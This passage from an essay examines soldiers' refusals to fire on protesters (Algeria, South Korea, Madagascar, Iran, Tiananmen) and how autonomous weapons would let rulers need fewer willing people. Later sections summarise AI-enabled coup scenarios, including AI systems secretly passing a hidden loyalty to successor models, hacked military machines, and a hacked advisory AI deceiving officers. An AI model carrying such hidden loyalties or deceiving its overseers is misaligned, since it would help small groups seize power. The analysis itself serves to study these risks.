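These shifts are modest, but they came from reading a single sentence. Nearly everyone had already heard the chant, so reading it could only bring it to mind. Only one in five had heard of the call for democratic control, so that statement was closer to new information. The officers' reaction fits Paine's argument that an army stands aside when it expects to survive the change of government. It also puts protesters in an awkward position, because demanding democratic control, which would make a future army safe for democracy, gives the present army a reason to shoot.

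Grewal also found that respondents who considered the protests entirely nonviolent were about 10 points more likely to expect restraint. Among senior officers the difference was about 35 points, but that estimate is unreliable because the sample included only 70 of them and, if they saw the protests as the other respondents did, only about ten thought there had been any violence. Respondents who opposed the 1992 coup that led to the civil war were about 5 points more likely to expect restraint than those who did not. This difference appeared only among people old enough to remember the war, which suggests that soldiers may learn restraint from massacres only if they lived through them.

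### Whether conscripts are more likely to refuse

If soldiers hesitate to fire on people like themselves, a ruler with a conscript army should be more vulnerable to protest than one with volunteers. During Algeria's 2019 protests, Cebul and Grewal (2022), in *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance*, reminded some Algerians that most of their soldiers were conscripts. Those people then expected less repression and were more willing to protest. Across countries from 1945 to 2013, nonviolent campaigns were roughly twice as likely to begin in a given year under conscription, which was also associated with larger protests and more defections.

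Johnson and Margulies (2025), in *Divided loyalty*, tested the idea on individual days of protest instead of whole campaigns. They identified more than 36,000 such days in 168 countries between 1997 and 2015 and recorded whether soldiers appeared and what they did. They found no evidence that conscripts were less likely to use violence. Governments with conscription were also more likely to send soldiers against protesters, the opposite of what one would expect if rulers feared that conscripts would refuse. They found weak evidence that soldiers are less violent where a larger share of the population serves.

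Part of this conflict is only apparent, because Cebul and Grewal mainly study what protesters believe and do, whereas Johnson and Margulies study what soldiers do. Most of the 36,000 protest days are also unlikely to have threatened a government. A conscript's conduct at a march about bread prices, where he has no reason to doubt that the government will survive, is weak evidence of what he would do in a revolution. The comparison may also overstate how violent conscripts are if people who trust them protest in more dangerous circumstances, but it may understate it if governments that routinely use soldiers send them to milder protests, where there is less reason to shoot.

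Johnson and Margulies have the more direct evidence on whether conscripts shoot, and it gives little support to the hope that conscription alone will keep soldiers from firing on protesters. The Algerian survey is consistent with this, since conscripts were no more likely than volunteers to expect restraint unless they had just read the chant. If both sets of findings are right, some protesters have relied on sympathy that soldiers did not feel.

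### Slow obedience in South Korea

Researchers may have disagreed about what causes defection because they grouped all kinds of it together. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, wrote that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to produce defection, although the 2008 data had shown no clear effect. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, separated the forms and found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, to speak up for the opposition or against the government, and to withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides are more common when the campaign is violent. Dahl and colleagues attribute this to the different burdens the two kinds of campaign put on soldiers. A soldier facing an armed rebellion may die if he stays and has rebels to join, whereas one facing unarmed protesters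 mainly has to avoid hurting them, and can often do so without leaving his post.

Pion-Berlin's *Military Dissent and Protest* describes Latin American armies that only partly carried out their orders. Commanders in Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru deployed as the president had ordered, then kept their troops at the rear or had them guard roads and shops while the police faced the crowd. Some Ecuadorian soldiers met protesters unarmed. Eighty were injured, and protesters captured 255. The motives Pion-Berlin gives include fear of prosecution and a professional distaste for police work, neither of which requires much sympathy for the crowd. This kind of restraint also left the police free to use as much force as they chose.

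The most consequential recent case began at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, when South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which can end martial law by a majority vote. An officer at the Capital Defence Command delayed flight clearance for the special forces' helicopters by more than half an hour. The soldiers broke windows and entered the building but never reached the chamber. Their commander later testified that Yoon had told him to get the lawmakers out. A colonel from another unit testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it credited the speed of the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers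 and police who carried out their duties passively.

Hardly anyone refused an order aloud that night. Each delay was short and could be explained innocently, which made it safe for the person responsible, and together the delays gave the lawmakers enough time. Some of these explanations may have been true. Many of the soldiers had little idea what they were there to do, and officers who expected to face prosecutors had a strong reason to claim afterwards that they had acted on conscience when they had only been confused.

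The soldiers' slowness worked because other institutions could use the delay. The soldiers only had to fail to carry out their orders for a few hours, which gave parliament time to vote against martial law. They did not have to overthrow Yoon or even decide whether he was right. Parliament later impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office. In a country without an independent parliament, the same slowness might only have delayed a crackdown by a few hours.

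### Madagascar and the step from refusal to coup

In Madagascar, soldiers who refused to fire on protesters went on to govern the country. Protests over power and water cuts began on 25 September 2025. According to the United Nations, at least 22 people died in the first days, some killed by security forces and others by gangs and looters. President Andry Rajoelina disputed the number. AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) reports that on 11 October an army unit known as CAPSAT announced that it would "refuse orders to shoot", clashed with gendarmes outside a barracks and drove into the capital to join the crowd. The unit had also urged other forces to refuse.

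By 12 October CAPSAT's officers were declaring that all orders to the army, navy and air force would come from their headquarters. Officers of the gendarmerie, whom protesters accused of several killings, admitted "faults and excesses" the same day and called for fraternity with the army. Rajoelina condemned what he called an illegal attempt to seize power. On 14 October parliament impeached him, and a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking over. He took the oath as president on 17 October.

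CAPSAT is an unlikely unit to overthrow a government because it is not a front-line force. DW's *Madagascar* (2025) explains that it handles personnel, logistics and technical services, which gives it control over much of what the rest of the army needs. An army of machines would still need people to do those jobs, so a refusal like CAPSAT's might remain possible even after riflemen had become unnecessary. The unit had brought Rajoelina himself to power by backing a revolt in 2009. Rose Mumanya, a risk analyst whom DW interviewed, said that he had since tried to put loyalists in other units, but that CAPSAT remained outside his influence. She added that its leaders had close ties to business elites who had grown suspicious of him. The refusal to shoot was convenient for CAPSAT's leaders, though it may also have been sincere, and it saved lives if other units followed it.

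A soldier who quietly aims over the crowd's heads cannot stage a coup, but he hardly restrains the ruler either. The collective refusals that do restrain a ruler require officers who trust one another, can reach other units and expect to be followed. A coup requires more or less the same things, so a country cannot easily remove its army's capacity to take power while keeping its capacity to refuse orders.

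Most armies that refuse do not go on to govern. Schiel, Powell and Faulkner (2020) found in *Mutiny in Africa, 1950–2018* that mutinies rarely escalate into coups, although a country that has had a mutiny is more likely to have a coup later. In Croissant and colleagues' data, six of the 21 armies that abandoned a dictator staged a coup, and four of those coups installed a new dictator. In half of the 14 countries where the army shifted its loyalty without a coup and opened the way to democracy, it secured significant privileges for itself during the transition.

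Presidents, including elected ones, therefore have a respectable reason to want weapons that do not depend on soldiers' consent. Yoon and Rajoelina would both have been safer with such weapons, and both said at the time that they were defending the constitution.

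## How governments find people who will shoot

South Korea's soldiers dawdled and Madagascar's changed sides, but Iran's security forces killed thousands of people within a few days in January 2026. Rulers have always found willing killers without machines, and this is a serious objection to the whole argument. A ruler needs only enough soldiers who will shoot, and he can choose them. The Jerusalem Post gives estimates of about 290,000 members for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, and up to 700,000 for the Basij, their militia. If only one in twenty members of the two forces were willing to shoot unarmed people, Iran would have nearly 50,000 such people, or about 250 for each of 200 cities.

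### Guards with nowhere else to go

Some rulers choose their soldiers and police by religious sect. Syria's Assad family belonged to the Alawite minority, roughly a tenth of the population, and gave Alawites most of the senior posts in the army and in the units that protected the capital. Bahrain has a Sunni royal family and a Shia majority. Its government keeps Shia almost entirely out of the army and police, and recruits Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen. Both governments' forces fired on protesters in 2011.

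Such guards may feel less guilt about shooting people from another group. They also have more to fear from a change of government. In the earlier model of a soldier's choice, P is the punishment for refusing alone, k is the guilt of firing and J is a new government's penalty for having fired. Suppose instead that the new government would punish a soldier for his sect whatever he did. J then no longer affects his choice, and he refuses only when he thinks that the others will refuse with a probability of more than

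1 − k/P.

With P at 10, J at 5 and k at 4, the threshold rises from 40 per cent to 60 per cent. He is as reluctant to kill as before, but he now needs much more confidence in his comrades before he will refuse.

The drawback for the ruler is that he has fewer people to choose from. In the earlier selectorate example, he could keep his coalition loyal for $1 million because 100,000 people were eligible to join it. If he trusts only a sect with 10,000 eligible members, a rival from the same sect can offer each supporter a better chance of a place, and keeping the coalition loyal costs $10 million. A rival from outside the sect would have no places for them, so keeping these guards loyal costs less when the challenge comes from protesters than when it comes from within their own sect.

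Relying on one sect also makes soldiers from outside it less reliable. After 2011, tens of thousands of Syrian soldiers, most of them Sunni, deserted. Bashar al-Assad had to depend on a few trusted units and on help from Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. His army collapsed in less than two weeks in late 2024, when those allies were busy elsewhere, but by then his forces had been killing his opponents for more than thirteen years.

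### Parallel forces and rich officers

A ruler can also split the security forces into several organisations with separate commands, so that if one rebels, another can fight it. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Its main purpose is to prevent coups, but it also lets the ruler send whichever force is most willing to shoot. Rulers who do this tend to promote officers for family, ethnic or religious ties, discourage joint exercises and move senior officers around before they can build a following.

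*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) describes how measures that protect a ruler against generals leave the forces badly trained, resentful and hard to supervise, and so more likely to defect in an uprising. These measures can therefore make the ruler more vulnerable to popular revolt. However, earlier research that Dworschak cites found that defection was least likely at a moderate level of counterbalancing.

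This drawback may also be avoidable. Some governments divide their forces so that each can specialise, and Dworschak finds that this makes defection less likely. Under President Habib Bourguiba, Tunisia's interior ministry had a large force trained to put down unrest, and the army stepped in only when that force could not cope. The army disliked helping to suppress the uprisings of 1978 and 1984, but there were no accounts of insubordination. In 2011, under Bourguiba's successor, the army sided with the protesters.

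Another advantage of a militia is that its members volunteer, so people who would hate the work can mostly stay out. Officers usually want more than the work itself. Iran's Revolutionary Guards control large construction and energy businesses, so their commanders have a strong reason to defend the system that lets them keep those businesses. But wealth makes officers loyal to a system more than to one man. Egypt's generals were also rich, and in 2011 they let their president fall and kept their businesses. A ruler who gives his commanders more also makes them better able to bargain with him or replace him.

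### Strangers, threats and stalled careers

Soldiers from far away have no relatives in the crowd and may not understand what people are shouting. In March 2011 about 1,500 Saudi soldiers and Emirati police entered Bahrain and guarded important sites, which left Bahrain's own forces free to clear the streets. A ruler who borrows troops owes something to the government that lent them, and that government can withdraw them.

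Threats work on soldiers the ruler cannot replace. If the punishment for refusing doubles from 10 to 20 in the model, a soldier with k at 4 and J at 5 needs to be 64 per cent confident that the others will refuse before he refuses, instead of 40 per cent. But somebody has to arrest the refusers. Soldiers who hear a public threat also learn that commanders expect disobedience, which may make them think others are more likely to disobey. And severe punishment mostly deters open refusal, because a soldier who aims high or reports sick is much harder to convict.

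Career pressure can draw people into repressive work without hatred or terror. In *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* (2020), Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel studied the careers of all 4,287 officers who served in Argentina from 1975 to 1983, under the dictatorship and just before it. Officers who had performed badly, and so were stuck in the hierarchy and at risk of discharge, were more likely than their successful colleagues to join the secret police, where doing unpleasant work could save their careers.

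Recruiting disappointed officers is perhaps the most worrying of the methods, because almost any army with competitive promotion produces them. The ruler sacrifices some competence, since these officers performed badly elsewhere. He must also reserve enough promotions to reward them, which presumably annoys the officers they overtake. These drawbacks seem unlikely to deter a ruler who mainly wants people tortured.

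### Iran in January 2026

Iran's government used most of these methods at once. Protests over inflation and the collapse of the currency began in Tehran's markets on 28 December 2025 and spread to all 31 provinces. Security forces killed some protesters in the first days. The killing became far worse on the evening of 8 January, after the government cut off the internet and telephones.

Investigators have documented fairly well who did the shooting. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran?* uses verified videos and eyewitness accounts to identify the Revolutionary Guards, including Basij battalions, as well as several police divisions and plain-clothes agents. Iran has never let the UN fact-finding mission into the country, but the mission interviewed witnesses from Tehran and two nearby cities. In the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international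 fact-finding mission* (2026), these witnesses describe forces firing shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds. The commander of the police special forces said the police had used no firearms. In September the mission concluded that security forces had killed people in every province and that the authorities had committed crimes against humanity, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026).

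The Guards and the Basij seem to have done most of the killing on 8 and 9 January. Witnesses from smaller cities, interviewed for the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), said these forces played the main role. The regular army is not officially supposed to deal with protests, but the Jerusalem Post reported that it guarded sensitive sites, which freed the Guards to confront the crowds. The government could therefore use soldiers it may not have trusted to shoot protesters, without ordering them to shoot.

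Less is certain about the orders. Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, said publicly on 3 January that rioters should "be put in their place". The UN mission cites a reported statement of 9 January in which the National Security Council told the forces to act "without any restraint". The witnesses from smaller cities said shoot-to-kill orders came between 8 and 9 p.m. on 8 January. The London-based broadcaster Iran International, citing sources inside the government, said Khamenei had directly ordered the killing and the council had authorised live fire. The UK Home Office's *Iran* (2026), a collection of published reports, repeats this account without confirming it.

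The timing and spread of the deaths support the idea of a central order, whoever gave it. The Norway-based group Iran Human Rights found that 91 per cent of the deaths it could date precisely fell on 8 and 9 January, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The group recorded killings in 30 provinces. Local commanders acting on their own would probably not have started killing on that scale at the same time.

No reliable total exists. The government announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 of the dead by name and regards this as a minimum. It also found that the list published by the president's office omitted 47 people whom provincial authorities or state media had named as dead. Ava Today's *HRANA publishes the names of more than seven thousand people killed* (2026) reports that the US-based news agency HRANA published a longer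 list of 7,007 names. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports that researchers counted at least 400 bodies in videos from a single morgue site near Tehran.

Most of the higher figures rest on anonymous sources. In the Home Office collection, an Iranian official told Reuters that at least 5,000 people had died, and a source in Iran told CBS News that activist groups believed the toll was at least 12,000 and possibly 20,000. Iran International also first estimated 12,000. It later raised its estimate to more than 36,500, citing secret documents, while Time reported 30,000, citing health ministry sources, according to haqqin.az (2026). Mai Sato, the UN's special rapporteur on Iran, said that neither the official figure nor the estimates in the tens of thousands could be verified (Iran International, 2026). The UN mission has "strong grounds to believe" that the true number is significantly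 higher than the government's. The deaths of people identified by name are enough to support the objection, because they show that the government found people who would shoot thousands of its citizens.

### Iranians who would not take part

Some members of the security forces apparently refused to fire, though the evidence is thin. The Iran Human Rights Society reported that the authorities had sentenced a young soldier named Javid Khales to death for refusing an order to fire on protesters, according to Fox News. The US State Department condemned the sentence, but it cited "reports", according to Iran International's *US condemns death sentence for Iranian soldier who refused to fire* (2026), so its statement adds little to the rights group's account.

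A member of the Guards said through an intermediary that he had stayed away from work since 8 January, citing severe depression. A police officer in Tehran said that many of his colleagues were close to breaking down despite a bonus of about $25, and that those with protesters in their own families struggled most. The elite units that commanders rely on most in a crisis are paid much better. The Jerusalem Post, which published both accounts, also reported that the Guards' intelligence organisation had publicly threatened to prosecute "insubordination, desertion or disobedience". Unconfirmed reports described secret directives to send those who refused orders to special military courts. The public warning suggests that commanders expected some of their forces to disobey.

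If these accounts are typical, the refusals were scattered, and scattered refusals restrain a ruler very little. When a man stays at home with a doctor's note, his colleagues can't tell whether he is refusing or ill, so he sets no example. The communications blackout presumably made refusals even harder to notice. Iran Human Rights collected testimony that many people who went out on 9 January did not know how many had died the night before, and members of the security forces may have known just as little about refusals in other cities.

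Reza Pahlavi, the exiled crown prince, had claimed that 50,000 military and security personnel had pledged loyalty to him. No such force appeared in January. The number may have been fictional, or thousands of people may each have been waiting for others to act first. Monitors recorded the most protests on 8 January and none on 14 January.

### The general who would not lead his army into Beijing

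China's leaders faced a refusal from much higher in the chain of command. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian came from hospital to a meeting in Beijing. His superiors told him to bring 15,000 soldiers of his 38th Group Army, with armoured vehicles and ammunition, to enforce martial law against the protests centred on Tiananmen Square. According to the transcript of his court martial, in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he objected that good and bad people were mixed together in the crowd, and told his superiors that those who had appointed him could also dismiss him. He then telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, but said that he could not command the operation himself.

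Torigian (2026) finds in *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* that Xu's refusal was less clear-cut than the legend suggests. The next day, fellow officers persuaded him to lead the troops after all, and he started giving instructions, unaware that the leadership had removed him overnight. His army went in without him. A court later sentenced him to five years in prison, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center. Jacobs and Buckley (2014) report in *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* that he served four of them, citing a historian who had interviewed him.

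Residents of Beijing delayed the army for longer than Xu did. On 20 May they blocked the convoys, and one unit spent three days surrounded by people who brought the soldiers food and argued with them. Commanders withdrew the troops because they feared losing them, and gave them about ten days of political instruction. Meanwhile the leadership assembled between 180,000 and 250,000 soldiers from across the country. Jacobs and Buckley report that Xu's defiance was one reason the force was so large.

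On 3 June the troops received orders to retake the square at any cost. One division commander kept his men in the suburbs and pretended his radio had broken. Others went in, and estimates of the civilian dead range from hundreds to more than 1,000. A former army driver recalls in Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion* that Xu's successors carried out the crackdown "with particular resolve" to show their determination. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that an isolated refusal may lead colleagues who fall under suspicion to shoot more readily to clear themselves.

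### What willing shooters cost

Those who think the check matters can reply that the need for willing shooters limits a ruler even when it fails to prevent a massacre, because he must keep paying his guards, share power with their commanders and accept a weaker army. China's leaders needed two weeks and up to a quarter of a million soldiers to clear largely unarmed crowds from Beijing in 1989. Iran maintains several overlapping forces, and Assad ended up depending on foreign governments.

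Building a force that will shoot protesters is expensive, but a ruler spends most of the money long before he gives the order. Iran's leaders founded the Revolutionary Guards in 1979 and had more than four decades to build them up before January 2026, when using them again cost comparatively little. A ruler can also save money by paying the elite units well and everyone else badly. And if Dworschak is right about specialised forces, a government can have a force that is competent at crushing protests without making its army disloyal.

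The reply applies much better to rulers who have not yet made these preparations. Yoon tried to seize control of parliament with soldiers nobody had selected for the purpose. Rajoelina had put loyalists in some units but not in CAPSAT. An elected president who wanted his own Revolutionary Guard would need money, recruits and probably several years, and his opponents would have time to notice. Dependence on people therefore protects better against a new dictatorship than against an established one.

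Even an established ruler still depends on the people who shoot for him. In Croissant and colleagues' study, most rulers whose armies fired on protesters soon lost office anyway, which may deter a ruler who thinks ahead from giving such an order.

The reluctance to shoot also protects some groups more than others. The Tehran police officer's account suggests that killing is hardest to organise when the victims include the shooters' own relatives, and rulers recruit from other sects, regions and countries to avoid this. A small minority that most soldiers already despise gets the least protection, because the ruler can use almost any unit against it.

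## How autonomous weapons would reduce a ruler's need for people

Iran's leaders had four decades to build forces that would shoot protesters, and Syria's Bashar al-Assad needed a loyal sect and help from abroad. Armed machines could make such forces much easier to build, because a ruler would have to find and keep fewer people willing to serve in them. The number of people needed would start to fall well before any machine could operate without human control.

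### From two people per machine to none

Suppose a ruler wants to use 1,000 armed machines in a city at once. The numbers below cover a single shift and are invented, except for the figure of two people per machine, which is the usual crew of a Reaper drone.

| Arrangement | People at the controls | If one of them does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation, two people per machine | 2,000 | One machine does not fire |
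| One operator approves the attacks of 50 machines | 20 | 50 machines do not fire |
| One supervisor watches 200 machines and can stop them | 5 | 200 machines attack anyway |
| No supervisor | 0 | Not applicable |

Remote operation does not reduce the number of people a ruler needs, and keeping each machine running day and night would take several crews. But it may leave operators who change sides without a weapon, because a commander can cut the link and give the machine to someone else. Soldiers can take their rifles with them when they change sides, which is how arms in Hungary changed hands within hours in 1956.

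Operators also find it harder than soldiers to hide a refusal. A soldier can aim over the crowd's heads without anyone being able to prove it, but a console can record every target an operator saw and how long he hesitated. In the earlier model of a soldier's choice, P was 10 (the punishment for refusing alone), k was 4 (the guilt of firing) and J was 5 (a new government's penalty for having fired). The soldier refused only if he thought it more than 40 per cent likely that the others would, because at 40 per cent refusing and firing both have an expected loss of 6. If he can refuse secretly and commanders catch only three in ten of those who do, his expected punishment falls to 3. That is less than his guilt, so he refuses whatever the others do. If a console records everything, he faces the full punishment of 10 again and, with J still at 5, refuses only above the 40 per cent threshold.

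When one person operates 50 machines, the machines steer themselves and look for targets, then ask the operator to approve each attack. An operator who refuses withholds far more force than a single foot soldier could, but the ruler can restore it within minutes by transferring the machines to another operator.

A comment under Heather Roff's essay on Duck of Minerva describes what a ruler could do with only this much automation. The operators would be fewer than the soldiers they replaced, less ready to risk their lives, and concentrated in a few places where digital records would make them easy to supervise. A few armed loyalists could then manage many unarmed operators. A ruler needs another regiment to disarm one that refuses an order, but ten guards with pistols may be enough to make 200 operators at desks obey, so the ruler depends mainly on the guards. The operators could still work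 slowly or badly, though the records would make that risky.

Supervisors have less power to refuse than operators because an attack goes ahead even if every supervisor goes on strike. The ruler therefore does not need to recruit anyone to supervise it.

When no one supervises an autonomous weapon after launch, people can refuse only before the launch. The technicians and officers who prepare the machines may then have to decide whether to refuse before anyone knows exactly whom the machines will kill. An order to load batteries is easier to obey than an order to shoot a particular student.

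Most rulers today could manage only the arrangements in the first two rows. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that most of the weapons in use in Ukraine were not fully autonomous. Palladium's *War by Other Means* reports that both sides have fielded some fully autonomous weapons, and that these have killed soldiers. One reason to expect more of them is that an enemy can jam the link to a remotely operated drone, and using a fibre-optic cable to avoid jamming limits the drone's range.

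A ruler may not need to wait for better machines. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as overreliance on automation, do not necessarily depend on accurate or advanced AI. The comparison is not specifically about weapons, but this finding fits the arrangement with the ten guards well.

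### Twenty operators instead of a thousand soldiers

In an earlier example, a ruler sent 1,000 soldiers to clear a city and needed 600 of them to obey. Each refused with probability 0.3, so about 700 obeyed and the operation almost certainly succeeded. Now suppose 20 operators with 50 machines each can do the same job. The ruler then needs only 20 of the roughly 700 people who would have obeyed anyway.

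A small force helps a ruler only if he can tell which soldiers are willing. If he picked 20 soldiers at random and needed 12 to obey, the same 60 per cent as before, he would succeed about 89 per cent of the time. With 1,000 soldiers he would be nearly certain to succeed, because the share who refuse varies much less in a large group than in a small one.

Suppose that he can, and that each operator he selects has only a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so a plan that needed every operator would probably fail. But if only 12 of the 20 have to obey, the plan fails only about twice in ten million attempts. A ruler who needs 20 people at the consoles can hire spares. With 25 operators, the chance that at least 20 obey is 99.9 per cent.

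The restraint therefore depends at least as much on how many refusals the ruler's system can tolerate as on the operators' consciences. If any one of the 20 could stop the whole operation, the same people would stop it 64 per cent of the time. Rulers have good reason to avoid such an arrangement, and some proposed safeguards try to impose something like it.

These figures assume that the operators decide independently. They might not if they share a room, because everyone would see the first person walk out, and refusal could spread as it did among Granovetter's 100 soldiers. But a ruler can put each of 20 operators in a different building and tell them all that the others are firing, which he could hardly do with 1,000 soldiers in a square.

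Forethought imagines a more ambitious version of this trick, in which coup plotters hack an AI system that most officers consult for advice. The plotters then use it to tell all of these officers at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers who want to do what other officers do would have good reason to go along, even if nearly all of them opposed the coup.

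### What loyalty costs

A smaller force can also be cheaper to keep loyal. If a ruler pays each of 50,000 soldiers a loyalty bonus of $2,000 a year on top of their wages, the bonuses cost him $100 million a year. If he replaces the soldiers with machines and a technical staff of 500, he can pay each technician a bonus of $50,000, 25 times what each soldier received, and spend only $25 million a year on bonuses.

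The ruler also has to pay for the machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At $18 an hour, a robot that worked day and night would cost about $158,000 a year, probably more than the soldiers it replaced would cost in a poor country. At less than $1 an hour, it would cost less than $9,000 a year. A comment on Bogosian's *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an essay defending such weapons, argues more generally that labour is the main cost of shooting someone and that autonomous weapons reduce the labour required.

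The saving on loyalty also depends on how many people could do the technicians' work. In the selectorate model, the cost of each supporter is the ruler's budget divided by the number of people eligible for the job. With a budget of $10 billion and 5 million people fit to be soldiers, each soldier costs $2,000, as in the example. Each technician costs $50,000 if 200,000 people have the necessary skills. But if only 2,000 people have them, each technician costs $5 million and the staff of 500 costs $2.5 billion, 25 times as much as the army.

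A small technical staff with rare skills may have more bargaining power than a large army. But a ruler can coerce the technicians instead of paying them millions, for example by confiscating their passports. He can also train more engineers or hire foreigners. If AI systems can do the technical work, the skills are no longer rare, and the technicians lose most of their leverage.

### Presidents, plotters and gradual change

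The main published versions of the argument differ on who would use such weapons and how suddenly. Roff's essay on Duck of Minerva is about dictators already in office. Roff assumes that the weapons will spread once advanced armies have developed them, and that governments unable to build their own will buy them openly or on the black market. A dictator would then have a strong reason to buy them for use at home, because rule through human agents has always been precarious. People are fickle and corruptible, and they want raises, status and favours, which machines do not need. Roff expects the weapons to be most useful when linked to systems that track people's movements and online activity.

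Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines the threat from people who do not yet have absolute power, including presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies. Soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An automated force might lack this loyalty, and the paper describes four ways a small group could use one to seize power.

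- A president insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the president, without settling which comes first.
- The head of an AI company has its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which pass it on until some of them reach the army.
- A group with much better hacking tools than anyone else takes over machines that belong to the armed forces.
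- A group builds its own force in secret, using automated factories with no workers who might alert anyone.

The first three require an army that has automated much, but not all, of its force. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. That condition matters because a half-automated army would still have many human soldiers who might intervene.

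A comment under Bogosian's essay gives an example of the first route. If an American president lost an election and refused to leave, human guards would escort him out of the White House. If he still held the launch codes for an "invincible robot army", he could use it to remove the guards.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a change that can happen without anyone plotting it. It argues that security forces connect a government to human values in two ways, and that automation weakens both. First, a government cannot treat these forces, or the part of the population they come from, too badly, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Second, the forces can refuse particular orders, either as organisations or as individuals.

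A government's need for soldiers restrains it even when nobody is considering a massacre. If most soldiers come from poor farming provinces, for instance, a ruler has a reason to keep food prices there tolerable. Once he needs fewer soldiers, that reason weakens, and he may neglect those provinces without deciding to oppress them. Kulveit and colleagues expect both democracies and dictatorships to automate, partly to keep up with rival states and partly because machines do not form power bases of their own, provided the government can control them.

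In Amodei's essay, the danger of autonomous weapons depends mainly on how many people have to cooperate to use them. A large enough swarm of armed drones could follow every citizen, and a handful of people might be enough to command it. Democracies have laws against turning the army on the population, such as the Posse Comitatus Act in the United States, but a few people with autonomous weapons could get around these laws and the norms that support them. A balance of power between countries would not help either, because each government could still use its drones against its own citizens, who would have none.

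Amodei made the point more concretely in an interview about Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He imagined 10 million drones controlled by one person or a small group, and asked who would hold the button and "who can say no".

Amodei's concern applies even to weapons that are not autonomous, if few enough people control them. Roff's concern applies only partly to such weapons, since their operators still need to be paid. Forethought's account assumes the most about technology because it depends on AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. In April 2025, Forethought considered it plausible that such AI would arrive within five or ten years.

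The accounts also differ in how much warning people would get. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the change should be visible early, perhaps in governments spending less on soldiers' families and caring less about the regions the soldiers come from. A hidden loyalty might produce no visible sign until the day of the coup. A lack of warning signs should therefore reassure us more about the gradual version than about the sudden one.

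### Two centuries of better weapons

No government has ruled with a robot army, so none of these accounts has data on one. The nearest historical evidence concerns older weapons. Jacob Gerner Hariri and Asger Mose Wingender of the University of Copenhagen traced the spread of 29 types of weapon, from small arms to combat helicopters, across all independent states between 1820 and 2010. According to ScienceBlog's *Modern arms technologies help autocratic rulers stay in power*, they found that autocracies with the most advanced arms are about 1.3 percentage points less likely to become democracies in any given year than those with the least advanced.

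A difference in the yearly chance of a transition adds up over a ruler's lifetime. If that chance were 2 per cent with old weapons and 0.7 per cent with new ones, the chance of a transition within 30 years would be about 45 per cent with the old weapons and 19 per cent with the new.

The finding counts against Arendt, who thought that better weapons made hardly any difference to the chances of a revolution. It supports the argument about refusal less strongly, because people operated the weapons in the study, so it cannot show what happens when nobody has to pull the trigger. Hariri and Wingender think that modern arms help a regime by letting it kill more protesters with fewer resources. If it also needs fewer soldiers, the ruler can be choosier about whom he sends, which is the same advantage he gains from having 20 operators.

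### People who load, repair and refuel

Autonomous weapons would still need people to write their software, replace their rotors, charge their batteries and deliver spare parts, and any of these people could refuse. Palladium predicts that machines will increasingly run combat while people move into a "tail" of maintenance, refinement and training. CAPSAT, the unit that brought down Madagascar's president, did this kind of work.

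These support workers might number far more than 20, but most of them are badly placed to prevent a killing. Programmers may finish their work years before a ruler gives the order. Mechanics may not know where a drone they service will fly next. A ruler who expects trouble can also stockpile fuel and parts.

Suppose that all the mechanics in the city example go on strike as soon as the shooting starts, and that 3 per cent of the working machines then break down each day. Of the 1,000 machines, 941 still work after two days and about 400 after 30 days. Iran's security forces did most of their killing in two days, so a strike like this would have taken effect too late for nearly all the victims. But a strike would worry a ruler who needed the machines to keep him in power for years, and it might deter him if he expected it.

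The people who load and launch autonomous weapons on the day of an attack have much more power to prevent a killing than other support staff do. They may know what the weapons are for, and the weapons can't fly until this work is done. But they are also the easiest support staff to screen and guard, because there are so few of them.

As AI takes over technical work, militaries will need fewer support staff, and software staff will probably be the first to be replaced. Amodei reported in January 2026 that AI was already writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers at Anthropic. Automating repairs and deliveries also requires capable robots, so mechanics may keep their leverage for longer. Forethought's fourth route to a coup, the secret force, depends on automating both the software work and the physical work.

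Armies may not automate quickly even when they can. A commenter defending Bogosian's position points out that in the 70 years after the Second World War, tank crews shrank only from six to four and destroyer crews from about 350 to 250. This is a good reason to expect existing armies to change slowly, but a weaker one to expect the same of a dictator who buys a new fleet of drones, since engineers designed tanks and destroyers around a crew.

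### When one fault affects every machine

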